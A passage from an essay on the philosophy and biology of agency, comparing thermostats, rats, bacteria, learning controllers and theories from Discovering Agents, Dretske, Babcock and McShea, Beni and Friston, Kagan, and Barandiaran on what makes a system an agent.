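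An experimenter finds these arrows by holding all but two variables fixed, varying one of the two and watching the other. Further experiments separate the goal from the means. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to adapt to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. The experimenter can also carry the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses. If the mouse's rule still changed with the location of the cheese, perhaps because the smell attracted it, the rule would not be changing in order to get the cheese. A variable counts as a decision only if the adaptation stops when the choice no longer has effects.

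*Discovering Agents* proves that this procedure finds the right diagram, but only under strong assumptions. For instance, agents must always choose a rule that is best for their goal, and must not switch between equally good rules without a reason. The homeostat seems to meet the informal definition, since its connections change when their effects do. But it stops at the first setting that works, so the proof doesn't cover it.

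### The thermostat and the people who designed it

*Discovering Agents* concludes that an existing thermostat is not an agent, because it carries on as before when someone reverses its heater. But its designers would probably have built a different thermostat if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. The paper applies the same reasoning to programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape a program's policy over many trials. The training process would produce a different policy in another environment, but the policy generally would not change once learning has stopped.

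In an online discussion of *Discovering Agents*, Roman Leventov objected that most readers think of agents as physical systems, and that it is strange to count a system combined with its creation process as an agent. This is strange, but it helps explain why a thermostat looks purposive. Someone other than the thermostat chose its wiring for the effects it would have.

Another commenter wondered whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. One of the paper's authors replied that the reflex would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, much as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. The author suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that are agentic in themselves. A human qualifies because people can adapt to new surroundings without evolving again. Proper agency seems more useful than inherited agency for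 ranking self-restoring systems, because nearly anything that evolved or was designed would count as part of some larger agent.

Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on which variables the investigator includes. In an appendix, *Discovering Agents* considers a blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. If the diagram includes all three, the blueprint is the decision. If the investigator leaves out the blueprint, the finished thermometer becomes the decision, because its makers would have built it differently if people measured temperature on another scale. The same could happen with a thermostat, which fails the reversed-heater test only if the investigator holds its construction fixed while reversing the heater. Holding it fixed is the right choice for someone asking about a thermostat that is already on the wall.

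### Rats and devalued food

Psychologists have run a similar test on animals. A hungry rat presses a lever and gets a food pellet. The rat may press because it has learned that pressing brings pellets and it wants them, or because earlier rewards have left it with a habit of pressing whenever it sees the lever. As long as pressing brings good pellets, both explanations predict that the rat will press.

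Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated the two by making the food worse, a method now called outcome devaluation. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) describe the procedure in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. Hungry rats first learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then paired eating the pellets with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, and after several pairings the rats ate fewer pellets. For a comparison group, they did not pair the pellets with the illness. When the rats could press the lever again, but received nothing for it, those with the aversion pressed less than the others.

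Withholding the pellets in the last stage is essential because, if pressing had still produced them, the rats could have learned during that stage that pressing now led to something nasty. Without the pellets, a rat had to combine what it knew about pressing with what it had since learned about the pellets. The homeostat can't do this, because it changes a connection only after that connection has failed.

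Devaluation changes the worth of the outcome, whereas a reversed heater changes which outcome the action produces. Contingency degradation is closer to the reversed heater. Suppose a rat has a 5% chance of getting food in each second when it presses, and no chance in other seconds. The experimenter then raises the chance in the other seconds to 5% too. Food still follows pressing as often as before, but pressing no longer makes food more likely. In a 1980 study, L. J. Hammond found that rats press much less after this kind of change. For the mouse on the ice, devaluation would be like spoiling the cheese, and degradation would be like delivering cheese wherever the mouse went.

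A fall in responding does not always mean that an animal was acting for the sake of the outcome, as Balleine and colleagues found. They trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and press a lever in a fixed order, with half the rats pulling first and half pressing first. After a single half-hour session in which the sequence earned sucrose solution, eight rats received lithium chloride at once and eight received it six hours later, too late to connect it with the sucrose. In a test without sucrose the next day, the rats injected at once performed the second action less than the others, but performed the first action just as often.

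In a second experiment, all the rats received the injection immediately, and half then tasted the sucrose again before the test. The rats that tasted it again performed the first action less than rats that had tasted only water, but the extra taste did not affect the second action. Balleine and colleagues conclude that the rats had to experience the sucrose as unpleasant before its new value could influence the first action. They attribute the change in the second action, which came just before the reward, to a Pavlovian process, in which an animal responds to signals of food without working out what its action will achieve.

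These results fit the definition in *Discovering Agents* fairly well, because a system needs to adapt only to changes it is aware of. A rat that hasn't tasted the sucrose since its illness may not yet know that it dislikes the taste. But the second action changed when the outcome lost value, even though, on this interpretation, the rat wasn't doing it for the outcome in the relevant sense.

### When practice turns into habit

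In 1982 Adams reported that rats stop adjusting to devaluation after enough practice. Rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing a lever pressed less after he devalued the pellets, while rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. If that is typical, practice can make an animal better at getting food but less responsive to whether the food is worth getting.

In 2011, *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* described the finding that extensive training makes actions habitual as replicated in many studies. Later results are much less consistent. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a 2019 review, notes that many studies found no habit even after extensive training, including one in which rats were trained on two actions that earned different foods. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in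 rats* reports that rats trained to press for alcohol still pressed less after free access to it, both after 50 sessions and after at least 100. The reduction was large on average, but with practice some rats became less sensitive to free access and others became more sensitive.

Attempts to produce the effect in people have also failed. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reports five failures to induce habits in the laboratory, including attempts to repeat the one experiment in which overtraining had apparently worked. In that experiment, people pressed keys for sweets or corn chips, in either one session or six sessions over three days. They then ate their fill of one food and could press the keys again.

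The order in which rats adjust to devaluation and ignore it can even be different. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats ignored devaluation after two and eight sessions, adjusted to it after sixteen, and ignored it again after extended training. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, 13 rats learned a task in which the lever slid into the cage at the start of each trial. They adjusted to devaluation after one session but had stopped adjusting by the sixth.

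So the amount of practice alone does not determine whether an animal stays sensitive to the effects of its actions. A lever that appears on cue may encourage a direct link between seeing the lever and pressing it. Rats also tend to stay more sensitive when extra presses bring extra food than when food becomes available only after some time has passed. Having two foods to choose between may keep an animal attending to what each action brings.

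A rat with a habit still differs from a thermostat. When Balleine and colleagues let their rats earn the devalued sucrose again, the rats soon cut back on both actions, including the one that had not changed in the test without sucrose. An overtrained rat could presumably learn from bad results in the same way. If so, it would pass the same test as the homeostat, which is to change what it does after failure. It would fail only the stricter test of changing before it has tried the action again.

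### Dretske on why learning matters

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a different reason for tying agency to learning, most directly in a 1999 article on the origins of agency. For him, an action is behaviour governed by thought, which requires that the thought cause the movement because of what it is about, and not through some unrelated property. If a soprano sings the word "glass" and the note shatters a glass, the meaning of the word has nothing to do with the breakage.

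Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's conditions for action. An output is an action if a type of internal state correlates with some feature of the surroundings, the system learns to produce that output when it is in that state, and it learns this partly because of the correlation. For example, a bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at one, finds it tasty, and comes to peck whenever it is in that state. The state now causes pecking because it indicated red pellets. If the state had occurred whether or not pellets were in view, pecking would not have reliably got the bird a pellet, and it would not have learned to peck in that state.

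In a thermostat, an internal state also indicates that the room is cold and causes heating. But the designers connected that state to the heating because they knew what it indicated. Dretske's plant example is the scarlet gilia, whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Something inside the plant must track the season and cause the change. Natural selection explains why plants with this link exist, but what an individual plant's internal state indicated did not cause the link to form in that plant.

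Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should count when evolution and design do not. One answer is that plants and thermostats would otherwise be agents, which Butlin calls simple but unsatisfying. He suggests that agents might also need some independence from the information that went into making them, but he doesn't claim to have fully justified this requirement. A stronger reason may be that learning gives the individual system a part in forming the link. That would explain why a bird's pecking belongs to the bird more than a flower's change of colour belongs to the flower, although someone who is content to locate agency in a lineage need not care about this difference.

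Butlin's own objection is that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a program that labels images, learns to give the label "panda" when its internal state indicates a panda, yet it pursues no goal. Its labels have no effect on which image comes next. Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning the contribution that an output makes to later success. In one common method, a program keeps an estimate *Q* of the total reward that will follow each action. After each action it moves the estimate in the direction of the error

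*R* + *γQ*<sub>next</sub> − *Q*,

where *R* is the immediate reward, *Q*<sub>next</sub> is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and *γ* is a number that discounts later rewards.

Suppose a heating controller must open a valve before it can light a boiler. Opening the valve earns 0 and lighting the boiler earns 1. All estimates start at 0, *γ* is 0.9, and each estimate moves by half of its error. In the first run, the estimate for the valve stays at 0 and the estimate for the boiler rises to 0.5. In the second, the error for the valve is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so its estimate rises to 0.225. The controller learns to open the valve because this lets it light the boiler, even though opening the valve does not itself warm the room.

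Butlin and *Discovering Agents* disagree about whether a trained program is still an agent once it stops learning. Butlin holds that it is, because its outputs still come from learning of the right kind. He accepts that a second program which had only learned to copy the first one's outputs from labelled examples could behave identically and not be an agent. Neither program is an agent by itself under the definition in *Discovering Agents*, because neither would adapt if the effects of its actions changed.

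| System | Would it change what it does if the effects changed? | Did it learn to do this because of the effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat | No | No |
| House controller, if someone enters new figures for its devices | Yes | No |
| Controller that learns which device warms the room | Yes | Yes |
| The same controller with learning switched off | No | Yes |

The last row is the best case for deciding between them. With learning switched off, the controller will run a reversed heater all night. Its history explains why it uses the heater but doesn't help predict what it will do tonight. If degrees of agency are meant to describe how a system now relates to its goal, the capacity to adapt seems to matter more than the history.

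### Versatile systems that cannot learn, and simple ones that can

Bennett's imagined species, which inherits all its responses and never learns, could satisfy his unity condition. But if digging began to drive prey away, its members would keep digging. On the view that an agent must adapt to changed effects, each member is like a thermostat with a very long list of rules, and only the species adapts, over many generations. This view is right that no individual digs because digging works, but it seems too harsh as a complete account of their agency, since each animal suits its movements to an enormous range of circumstances.

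The house controller, which selects its means, is a milder case. If someone reverses the heater but the controller's figures for what each device does stay the same, it will still choose the heater on a dark morning. If someone enters the new figures, it will stop choosing the heater without having to try it first. An ordinary thermostat has nowhere to enter such information. The controller therefore has some of the flexibility that the view requires, but it depends on people to update its figures.

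Very simple systems can pass the test without help. Suppose a designer gives a thermostat an extra rule to swap its "on" and "off" signals if the room is below 66 degrees and has kept cooling for ten minutes with the device on. If someone then reverses the heater so that it cools, this thermostat soon stops cooling a cold room. It can't warm the room with a cooling device, but it will use the device to cool the room on a hot day. It has only one device, so the number of means cannot explain why it does better than a thermostat with a spare heater.

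The swapping thermostat may not have adapted its policy at all, since its policy could have always included swapping the signals under certain conditions. The commenter who asked about reflexes raised a similar problem, doubting that a physical system divides neatly into a policy and the things that change it. A *Discovering Agents* co-author replied that the division follows naturally if the same situation repeats many times. But the result then depends on what counts as one repetition. If it is a single heating cycle, the policy changes between cycles, whereas if it is a whole winter, one fixed policy covers everything the thermostat does.

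The problem also affects much more capable systems. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues observe that people can teach language models some things in a prompt. A model can therefore change what it does within a conversation even if its weights stay fixed, so a model that is no longer in training may still be able to adapt.

A defender of the view can accept that the swapping thermostat adapts, and rank it low because it adapts to so little. *Agency from a causal perspective* proposes measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it performs afterwards, and how many changes in its surroundings and how many changes of goal it can adapt to. The swapping thermostat adapts to one kind of change, after ten minutes. The homeostat adapts to many that Ashby did not specifically provide for, but only by trying settings until one happens to work. A rat can adjust to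 devalued food before it presses the lever again. In the recordings that Lee and McShea used, the bacterium swam towards a chemical it could not digest and showed no sign of adjusting, but the recordings were too short to rule out slower changes.

This ranking is more plausible than a simple pass or fail, but it puts the swapping thermostat above a house controller with fixed figures, even though the controller has more options and chooses among them better in ordinary weather. *Agency from a causal perspective* treats range of options and adaptation as separate dimensions, and does not specify how much of one would make up for a lack of the other.

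## Agency as layers of internal control

The thermostat that swaps its signals and the rat that stops working for spoiled food both change their behaviour when the results get worse. The thermostat does this with one extra rule, while the rat uses a nervous system whose parts regulate one another. Some philosophers and scientists think this difference matters more than how widely the behaviour varies. They think a system's degree of agency depends on how much of the control over its behaviour is internal and how that control is organised.

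### Fields outside and fields inside

Babcock and McShea hold that a goal-directed thing gets its direction from a larger structure around it, which they call a field. A dung beetle, for example, uses polarised light in the sky to leave a dung pile without circling back to it. When experimenters fitted beetles with shields that hid the sky, the beetles could not navigate away from the pile. Babcock and McShea conclude that the light guides the beetle, because its neurons contain no information about which way to go. The experiment shows that the beetle needs the light, but the beetle's wiring determines what it uses the light for. Babcock and McShea accept that nobody can tell from a field alone whether something in it will behave in a goal-directed way.

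Gravity guides a rock down a well, so on this account the rock is minimally goal-directed. But it has almost no agency, because no part of it directs any other part. Agency arises when the guiding field and the thing it guides are both inside the system.

Babcock and McShea compare two swimmers who move away from a beach. A rip current carries one of them out, while the other swims out to escape some noisy children. The noise comes from outside her, but a large pattern of brain activity, corresponding to a desire for quiet, directs a smaller motor centre, which directs the neurons that drive her muscles, so her own parts control her movement. By "control" they mean that changes in one thing reliably show up in another, so someone who throws dice determines how they land but doesn't control it.

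A system has more agency the more levels it has at which larger structures direct smaller ones, and the more of these hierarchies it runs in parallel. A bacterium has a few levels and controls its flagellum. In the beetle, the optic lobe directs a central region of the brain, which directs smaller regions within it. The beetle's separate systems for steering round obstacles, detecting odours and regulating its internal state each add to its agency.

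A thermostat is harder to place because its rank depends on whether a level requires containment or only control. The air in the room surrounds the sensor and directs it from outside. The switch controls the furnace, since a change in the switch reliably changes the furnace, but it isn't a larger structure with the furnace inside it. The thermostat therefore ranks with the rock, at no levels, if containment is required, and slightly higher, at one level, if control is enough.

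Babcock and McShea treat a wide range of behaviour as a product of internal structure. A beetle can't thread a needle because it lacks the nested systems needed to do it. Having several means is therefore evidence of agency rather than part of what agency is. Still, a back-up heater with its own switch is a second, partly independent system, so on their account it should add a little agency even though no higher-level system controls when it is used. The house controller should add more, because it directs all the devices.

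### Does guidance from outside reduce agency?

Guidance by an external field makes something goal-directed, as any agent must be, yet external guidance is also supposed to reduce agency. Babcock and McShea answer this apparent conflict by saying that "external" is relative to the thing being guided. The swimmer's desire for quiet is external to her motor centre but internal to her. Similarly, the chemical gradients that spread across an embryo are outside each cell they guide but inside the embryo.

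At the boundary of the whole organism, however, any outside field that controls behaviour does take agency away. So a bacterium that wanders where there is no food gradient has more agency than one that follows a gradient towards food, and a beetle with its eyes covered has more than one that can see. Babcock and McShea accept this. They think agency, like many other biological traits, is most useful in moderation, and that organisms benefit from giving some of it up to their surroundings.

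The result is consistent, but it makes the scale awkward for self-restoring systems. Suppose a fault disconnects a thermostat's sensor and an internal timer starts running the furnace instead. The room's temperature no longer affects the furnace, so by this scale the thermostat would gain agency just as it loses the ability to keep the room warm. The scale seems to measure independence from the surroundings more than how a system pursues a goal.

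How much agency a system has also depends on where the system ends. Babcock and McShea give a hurricane some agency because its rotating winds direct the eye and the wall of cloud around it, which are parts of the hurricane. By the same reasoning, Bedau's magnetic pendulum should have some agency if the system includes the magnet, because a field inside the system then directs the bob. If the system is only the bob and its string, the magnet is another outside influence and adds no agency.

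### One piece of information, many responses

In *The Natural History of Desire*, Spurrett (2015) details the philosopher Kim Sterelny's theory of how animals use information. The theory starts with a detection system, which produces one kind of response to one signal. A cockroach that runs from a gust of air comes close to this. An animal can improve on such a system by using several signals to detect the same thing. A reed warbler, for instance, judges whether an egg is a cuckoo's from the egg's size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has been near the nest.

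The corresponding improvement in behaviour is response breadth, the ability to respond to one piece of information in several ways. A vervet monkey that recognises a martial eagle may hide, get ready to fight or only become more alert. When an animal has both improvements, Sterelny calls its internal state a decoupled representation, because the state tracks something in the world but does not have the function of controlling any particular behaviour.

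Response breadth is close to having several means, but several means count towards it only if the same information can lead to more than one of them. The thermostat with a back-up heater has two means, but the heaters start at different temperatures, so each signal has only one response. In the house controller, the information that the room is cold can lead it to raise the blinds or light the heater.

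Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, discusses an objection Sterelny himself mentions. The monkey might be registering "eagle close by", "eagle some way off" and "eagle far away", with one fixed response to each. Its perception would then be finer, but its responses would be as fixed as before. Sterelny answers that the representation of an eagle as such still isn't tied to one response.

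Papineau prefers a different test. He counts a representation as decoupled if it leads to different behaviour when the animal wants different things. An animal that sees a fruit tree may climb it when hungry and rest in its shade when hot. The house controller could pass a modest version of this test if it raised the blinds on sunny winter days and lowered them on sunny summer ones. A frog might not pass, because it seems to use separate visual information for catching prey, avoiding obstacles and escaping threats.

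Response breadth would be hard to turn into a scale, because someone would have to decide whether hiding in a bush and hiding in a tree are one response or two. It is also an imperfect guide to what happens inside an animal. *Decoupled Representation* (2005), a post on the blog *Philosophy, et cetera*, points out that an animal might choose among many responses using only immediate cues, or use long-term memory to choose between two. Christensen (2009), in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, argues that decoupled representation, properly understood, is found throughout multicellular animals and does not capture what is special about beliefs. If so, decoupled representation distinguishes a beetle from a thermostat but does little to rank a beetle against an ape.

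Sterelny might not want to use it for such a ranking anyway. The philosopher Susan Hurley proposed mapping systems that control behaviour by asking to what extent animals are intentional agents. Replying in *Charting control-space*, Sterelny doubts that everyday psychological concepts are the right ones for the map.

### How far ahead a model reaches

Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, base advanced agency on temporal depth, the ability of a system's internal model to cover the past and future, including what would follow from actions it has not taken. They use the free energy principle, a theory on which we can describe self-organising systems as keeping a quantity called variational free energy low. For a model *m*, an observation *o* and hidden causes *s*, it is

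*F* = −log *P*(*o* | *m*) + KL[*Q*(*s*) ‖ *P*(*s* | *o*, *m*)].

The first term is the surprisal of the observation, which is larger when the observation is less probable under the model. The second term measures how far *Q*, the system's estimate of the causes, is from the estimate the model implies given the observation. This term is never negative, so *F* is at least as large as the surprisal. An animal that feels too warm can lower *F* by updating its estimate or by moving into the shade.

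Beni and Friston think this description applies too widely to identify agents. It even fits a cup of tea cooling to room temperature, although the cup predicts nothing. Advanced agents also take account of expected free energy, which is the expected surprisal of the sensations an action would bring minus the information the agent expects to gain from the action.

Their example is someone with a cup of tea that may be too hot. Suppose she thinks the chance of this is 1/2, and being scalded has a probability of 1/64 in her model, so a scald has a surprisal of 6 bits and no scald has about 0.02. If she drinks normally, the expected surprisal is about 3.01 bits. She also learns whether the tea is hot, and subtracting this 1 bit of information leaves an expected free energy of about 2.01 bits. A cautious sip gives her the same information without the risk, so its expected free energy is about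 −0.98 bits. If she adds enough cold milk to make the tea safe either way, the expected free energy is about 0.02 bits, because she avoids a scald but learns nothing. The sip has the lowest expected free energy of the three.

An ordinary thermostat has no such model. Beni and Friston use it as an example of negative feedback, and rank systems that plan above systems that only respond. Moving from responding to planning resembles moving from homeostasis to allostasis, in which an organism acts before a disturbance pushes it off course.

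Temporal depth does not require several means. A thermostat with one furnace could predict that a cold house takes two hours to warm and start heating at five in the morning. If it decides every hour for eight hours whether to run the furnace, it has 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, schedules to compare. Adding another means, such as a back-up heater, does not add any prediction. It gives a planner more plans to consider, but does not extend how far ahead the planner predicts.

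Beni and Friston disagree with Babcock and McShea about nesting. They say a single cell can have hierarchical depth and still lack advanced agency if its hierarchy has no temporal depth. But they report no measured depth for any actual system. They also say that the relevant systems "look as if they" evaluate the consequences of their choices, and warn against reading features of their models literally into organisms. It is therefore unclear whether the depth is in the organism or only in the scientist's description of it.

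### Rules that change

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Brett Kagan and colleagues sort systems by how they transform information. Here, *I* is the input, *R* is the output and *t* is time, with random noise left out.

- Class I systems have no memory and only scale their input: *R*(*t*) = *α*(*t*)*I*(*t*). The factor *α* may change over time but doesn't depend on the input.
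- Class II systems can have memory and can change the input in ways that nobody could reverse from the output, but their rule *T* is fixed: *R*(*t*) = *T*[*I*(*t*)].
- Class III systems have a rule that changes with their own past outputs: *R*<sub>*t*</sub> = *T*<sub>*t*</sub>[*I*<sub>*t*</sub>] and *T*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *G*(*T*<sub>*t*</sub>, *R*<sub>*t*</sub>).

Kagan and colleagues propose that every agent must be in Class III, though not everything in Class III is an agent. They simulated one example of each class. Their Class II example was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has received. Their Class III example was a memristor that also adjusted its own sensitivity and baseline.

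| | Thermostatic switch | Memristor | Adaptive memristor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output plotted against input | Two fixed levels of response | A loop that repeats | A loop that drifts |
| Sensitivity to input | Constant | Settles to a constant | Rises as the input speeds up |
| Delay between input and output | None | Small and constant | Keeps growing |

The results separate the three simulated devices clearly, but the first is a poor model of a thermostat. Its switch goes on and off at regular intervals regardless of input, whereas a real thermostat's switch responds to the temperature. Kagan and colleagues also classify thermostats inconsistently, putting on-off thermostats in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats, which are the same kind of controller, in Class II. An on-off thermostat with two limits belongs in Class II because it has a memory. When the temperature is between the limits,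 whether the furnace is on depends on which limit the room reached last. This thermostat is still below Class III, so the misclassification does not affect their conclusion that it is not an agent.

The boundary between Classes II and III is harder to defend. Kagan and colleagues say that the ordinary memristor has a fixed rule because its resistance changes according to an equation that stays the same. But the adaptive memristor also adjusts itself according to equations that stay the same. If its sensitivity and baseline count as part of its state, it has a fixed rule too.

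By this criterion, the number of means doesn't affect a system's class. A back-up heater doesn't change the class of a thermostat, and extra devices don't change the class of a house controller with fixed figures. A controller that learns which device warms the room can reach Class III whether it has one heater or ten. Class III doesn't require learning, since the adaptive memristor reaches it by only adjusting itself to its own recent activity.

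### Layers that change nothing

Suppose someone puts ten relays between a thermostat's switch and its furnace, and each relay closes when the one before it closes. The furnace runs as before, apart from a tiny delay. But one part now controls another in ten more places, so if agency increased with the number of levels of control, the relays would make the thermostat more of an agent.

Babcock and McShea have a partial answer. They say the link between complexity and agency is a rule of thumb, so many nested systems make a high level of agency likely but don't guarantee it. Their reason is that control can be unreliable, as when a leg doesn't do what its owner wants. That reason doesn't apply to the relays, which are perfectly reliable. Babcock and McShea could require the layers to contain one another, but someone could also build useless layers that meet this requirement.

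A better count would include only layers that could change behaviour. *Agency* (2024) describes action as a set of nested control systems in which higher systems set the goals of lower ones. A unit that lowers a thermostat's set point when electricity becomes expensive is a real layer in this sense, even during a winter when the price never changes. The relays are not, because they would only pass on the signal whatever the circumstances. But this reply makes the ranking depend on what the system would do, not only on its internal structure.

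Kagan and colleagues exclude the relays more directly. They put even the most elaborate Rube Goldberg machine, a chain of devices that does a simple job in a complicated way, in Class I because its steps follow fixed, reversible rules. However, they also classify a system by the most advanced process it contains. A thermostat would therefore count as Class III if someone added an adaptive amplifier to its sensor and a second component that exactly cancelled the amplifier's effect, even though the thermostat's behavior would not change.

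It is harder to judge whether a planner has more agency than a lookup table that makes the same choices. One house controller might predict the effects of its devices, while another looks up its choices in a table. With 100 indoor temperatures, 100 outdoor temperatures and ten levels of sunlight, the table needs 100,000 entries. The two controllers make the same choice in every situation the table covers, but the planner would rank higher on Beni and Friston's criterion. Kagan and colleagues argue that behaviour can mislead, since the best poker player may lose through bad luck. But that player would win with better cards, and no change in the weather would make the two controllers choose differently.

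If someone replaces the heater with a weaker one, the planner needs only one new figure, while the other controller may need thousands of new entries.

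## Agency as pursuit of a goal that is the system's own

The planner and the lookup table both hold whatever temperature someone enters. If the household turns the dial from 68 to 50 before a holiday, both controllers let the house cool and then hold it at 50, and neither is any worse off. On one view, this disqualifies them both as agents, because the set point matters to the people in the house and not to the device. Extra means don't help, because a controller with a hundred heaters that always picked the cheapest and learned to use any new one would still be pursuing a temperature that someone else chose for their own reasons.

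A mammal is different, since it dies if its body gets too cold. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) bases its definition of agency on this kind of difference. It starts from the rough idea that an agent does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in some environment. Many earlier definitions use the hard words in that sentence without explaining them. Russell and Norvig's, for example, counts anything as an agent if we can view it as sensing its environment and acting on it, which would include a thermostat.

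### Three conditions

**Individuality.** Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an agent must draw its own boundary with its surroundings. A desk, a pen, a computer and a lamp form a "workplace" only because someone uses them together. If every system needed an observer to say where it ended, the observer would need another observer, and so on. A thermostat doesn't draw its own boundary, so an investigator can choose whether to count the heaters as part of the system.

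**Interactional asymmetry** requires an agent to be an active source of its interactions with its surroundings. This is hard to define precisely. An agent need not supply most of the energy, because a gliding bird takes its energy from the wind and gliding is still something the bird does. Statistical measures of influence don't settle the question either. A person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off move in almost the same way after the first split second, so they would be hard to tell apart by such measures.

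Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look for changes that the agent makes to the conditions of the interaction. Let *S* be the state of the agent, *E* the state of its surroundings, and *Q* the conditions that govern how each affects the other. Then

d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*) and d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*).

These equations treat the two sides alike. The asymmetry comes from a further equation, which holds only for some interval *T*:

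Δ*p* = *H*<sub>*T*</sub>(*S*), where *p* is part of *Q*.

The diver's muscles change *S*, and this changes *p* because the ground no longer holds her up. Gravity then pulls her down, as it does the person who slipped, but unlike that person, she brought about the change herself.

A thermostat arguably passes this test, since closing the switch changes how the room gains heat. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition of the interaction or as another variable in it. So any argument that the thermostat is not an agent has to rely on the other two conditions.

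**Normativity.** An agent's activity must succeed or fail by a norm that the agent itself generates. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the patient's own body, but they are not actions, because they don't succeed or fail by any standard of hers. A planet's motion isn't agency either, because a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. An observer's opinion about how well a system is doing is not enough, so Barandiaran and colleagues say that researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if it only optimises a function that someone fixed from outside.

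They apply the three conditions to five cases.

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

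Whether a system is an agent depends on the interaction. The kitten is not an agent when it is warmed, because its mother does the warming, but it could be one when it crawls towards her.

### The candle and the bacterium

On this view, a system's norms come from its upkeep. The chemical reactions in a cell build its membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together to go on reacting. The cell constantly loses energy and material, so it falls apart if these reactions stop. Food is therefore good for the cell and poison is bad for it, regardless of what anyone thinks.

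Under the full, more general definition, an agent is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if isolated. The network needs certain conditions in its surroundings, and the agent changes its interaction with those surroundings in ways that help keep some of its processes going.

A candle flame has part of this. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax, the vapour burns, and the hot air rises and draws in fresh oxygen, so the flame helps to produce the conditions it needs. *Embodied cognition and circular causality* (Vernon, Lowe and colleagues, 2015) describes Mark Bickhard's distinction between self-maintaining and recursively self-maintaining systems. A self-maintaining system, such as the flame, contributes to the conditions that keep it going. A recursively self-maintaining system, such as the bacterium, can also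 switch between different ways of doing so as its circumstances change. The flame can't do this, so it goes out when the wax is gone.

A bacterium can switch between swimming straight and tumbling. If its metabolism helps to determine how often it tumbles, metabolism and swimming form a loop, because swimming brings the cell to food and the food sustains the metabolism.

Barandiaran and colleagues give their verdict only for swimming that depends on metabolism. They leave open how to judge useful behaviour from a mechanism that operates independently of the rest of the organism, such as a reflex. The *E. coli* in Lee and McShea's recordings swam towards a chemical they could not digest. A mechanism that responds only to the concentration outside the cell would produce this behaviour, because it works the same way whether or not the chemical feeds the cell. So two bacteria that swim up the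 same sugar gradient might differ in agency because of how their swimming is connected to the rest of the cell.

Bickhard's stronger condition requires something like several means, since a system with only one process of self-maintenance can't switch to another. Two can be enough, as with the bacterium's two kinds of movement. But a controller with a hundred heaters doesn't meet the condition, because none of the heaters keeps the controller in existence.

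### How flexible means come back in

Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, give flexible means a more explicit role. They set three minimal requirements for goal-directed behaviour.

1. The system starts an action in relation to a goal.
2. While carrying it out, the system compensates for disturbances or tries a different strategy.
3. The action ends in a way that makes sense given the goal. The system may register success and move on, persist, or give up coherently.

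Suppose a woman reaches for a cup because she is thirsty. If someone knocks her arm, she corrects the movement, and if a chair is in her way, she uses the other hand. She stops reaching once she has the cup, or if she notices that the tap is closer. Using the other hand is a change of strategy, but correcting the movement alone would meet the second requirement. A system therefore needs some flexibility, but not several means to its goal.

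A thermostat seems to come close to meeting all three requirements if judged by its behaviour alone. It starts the furnace at 66, runs it longer if a window is open, and stops at 70. But it lacks the organisation behind the goal. For Barandiaran and Rama, goals form a network in which some serve others, and the whole network helps to maintain the system. An action goes wrong when it fails to fit with the others. They use this to explain a well-known mistake. A baby who has found a toy several times in one place may keep reaching there after watching someone hide it in another. In their view, the baby meets the requirements for goal-directed behaviour, and the error occurs because coordination among its goals and habits breaks down.

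The norms in this example come from habits, not directly from metabolism. Barandiaran and Rama compare a habit to a riverbed, which channels the water that in turn cuts it deeper. A single habit that reinforces itself is more like a parasite than a subject with goals. But when many habits depend on one another, each can help or harm the whole, which gives a standard for success that goes beyond staying alive.

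López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, add anticipation. They distinguish four conditions that other writers often run together:

- autonomy, in which a system regenerates the structures that keep it going
- goal-directedness, in which it maintains itself in ways that favour its survival
- agency, in which its own organisation lets it adjust its dealings with its surroundings in the light of possible futures
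- open-endedness, in which it can rebuild what it measures, what it acts with and the norms it follows

A system can therefore maintain itself and have a goal without being an agent. A living system can anticipate because its structures act, decay and get replaced on different timescales. An enzyme, for example, may speed up a reaction in a fraction of a second but last for hours, so a cell that replaces its enzymes is preparing for future reactions.

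Open-endedness involves acquiring means in a stronger sense than learning what existing outputs do. The controller that learns which device warms the room can't build a new output or change the norm it serves.

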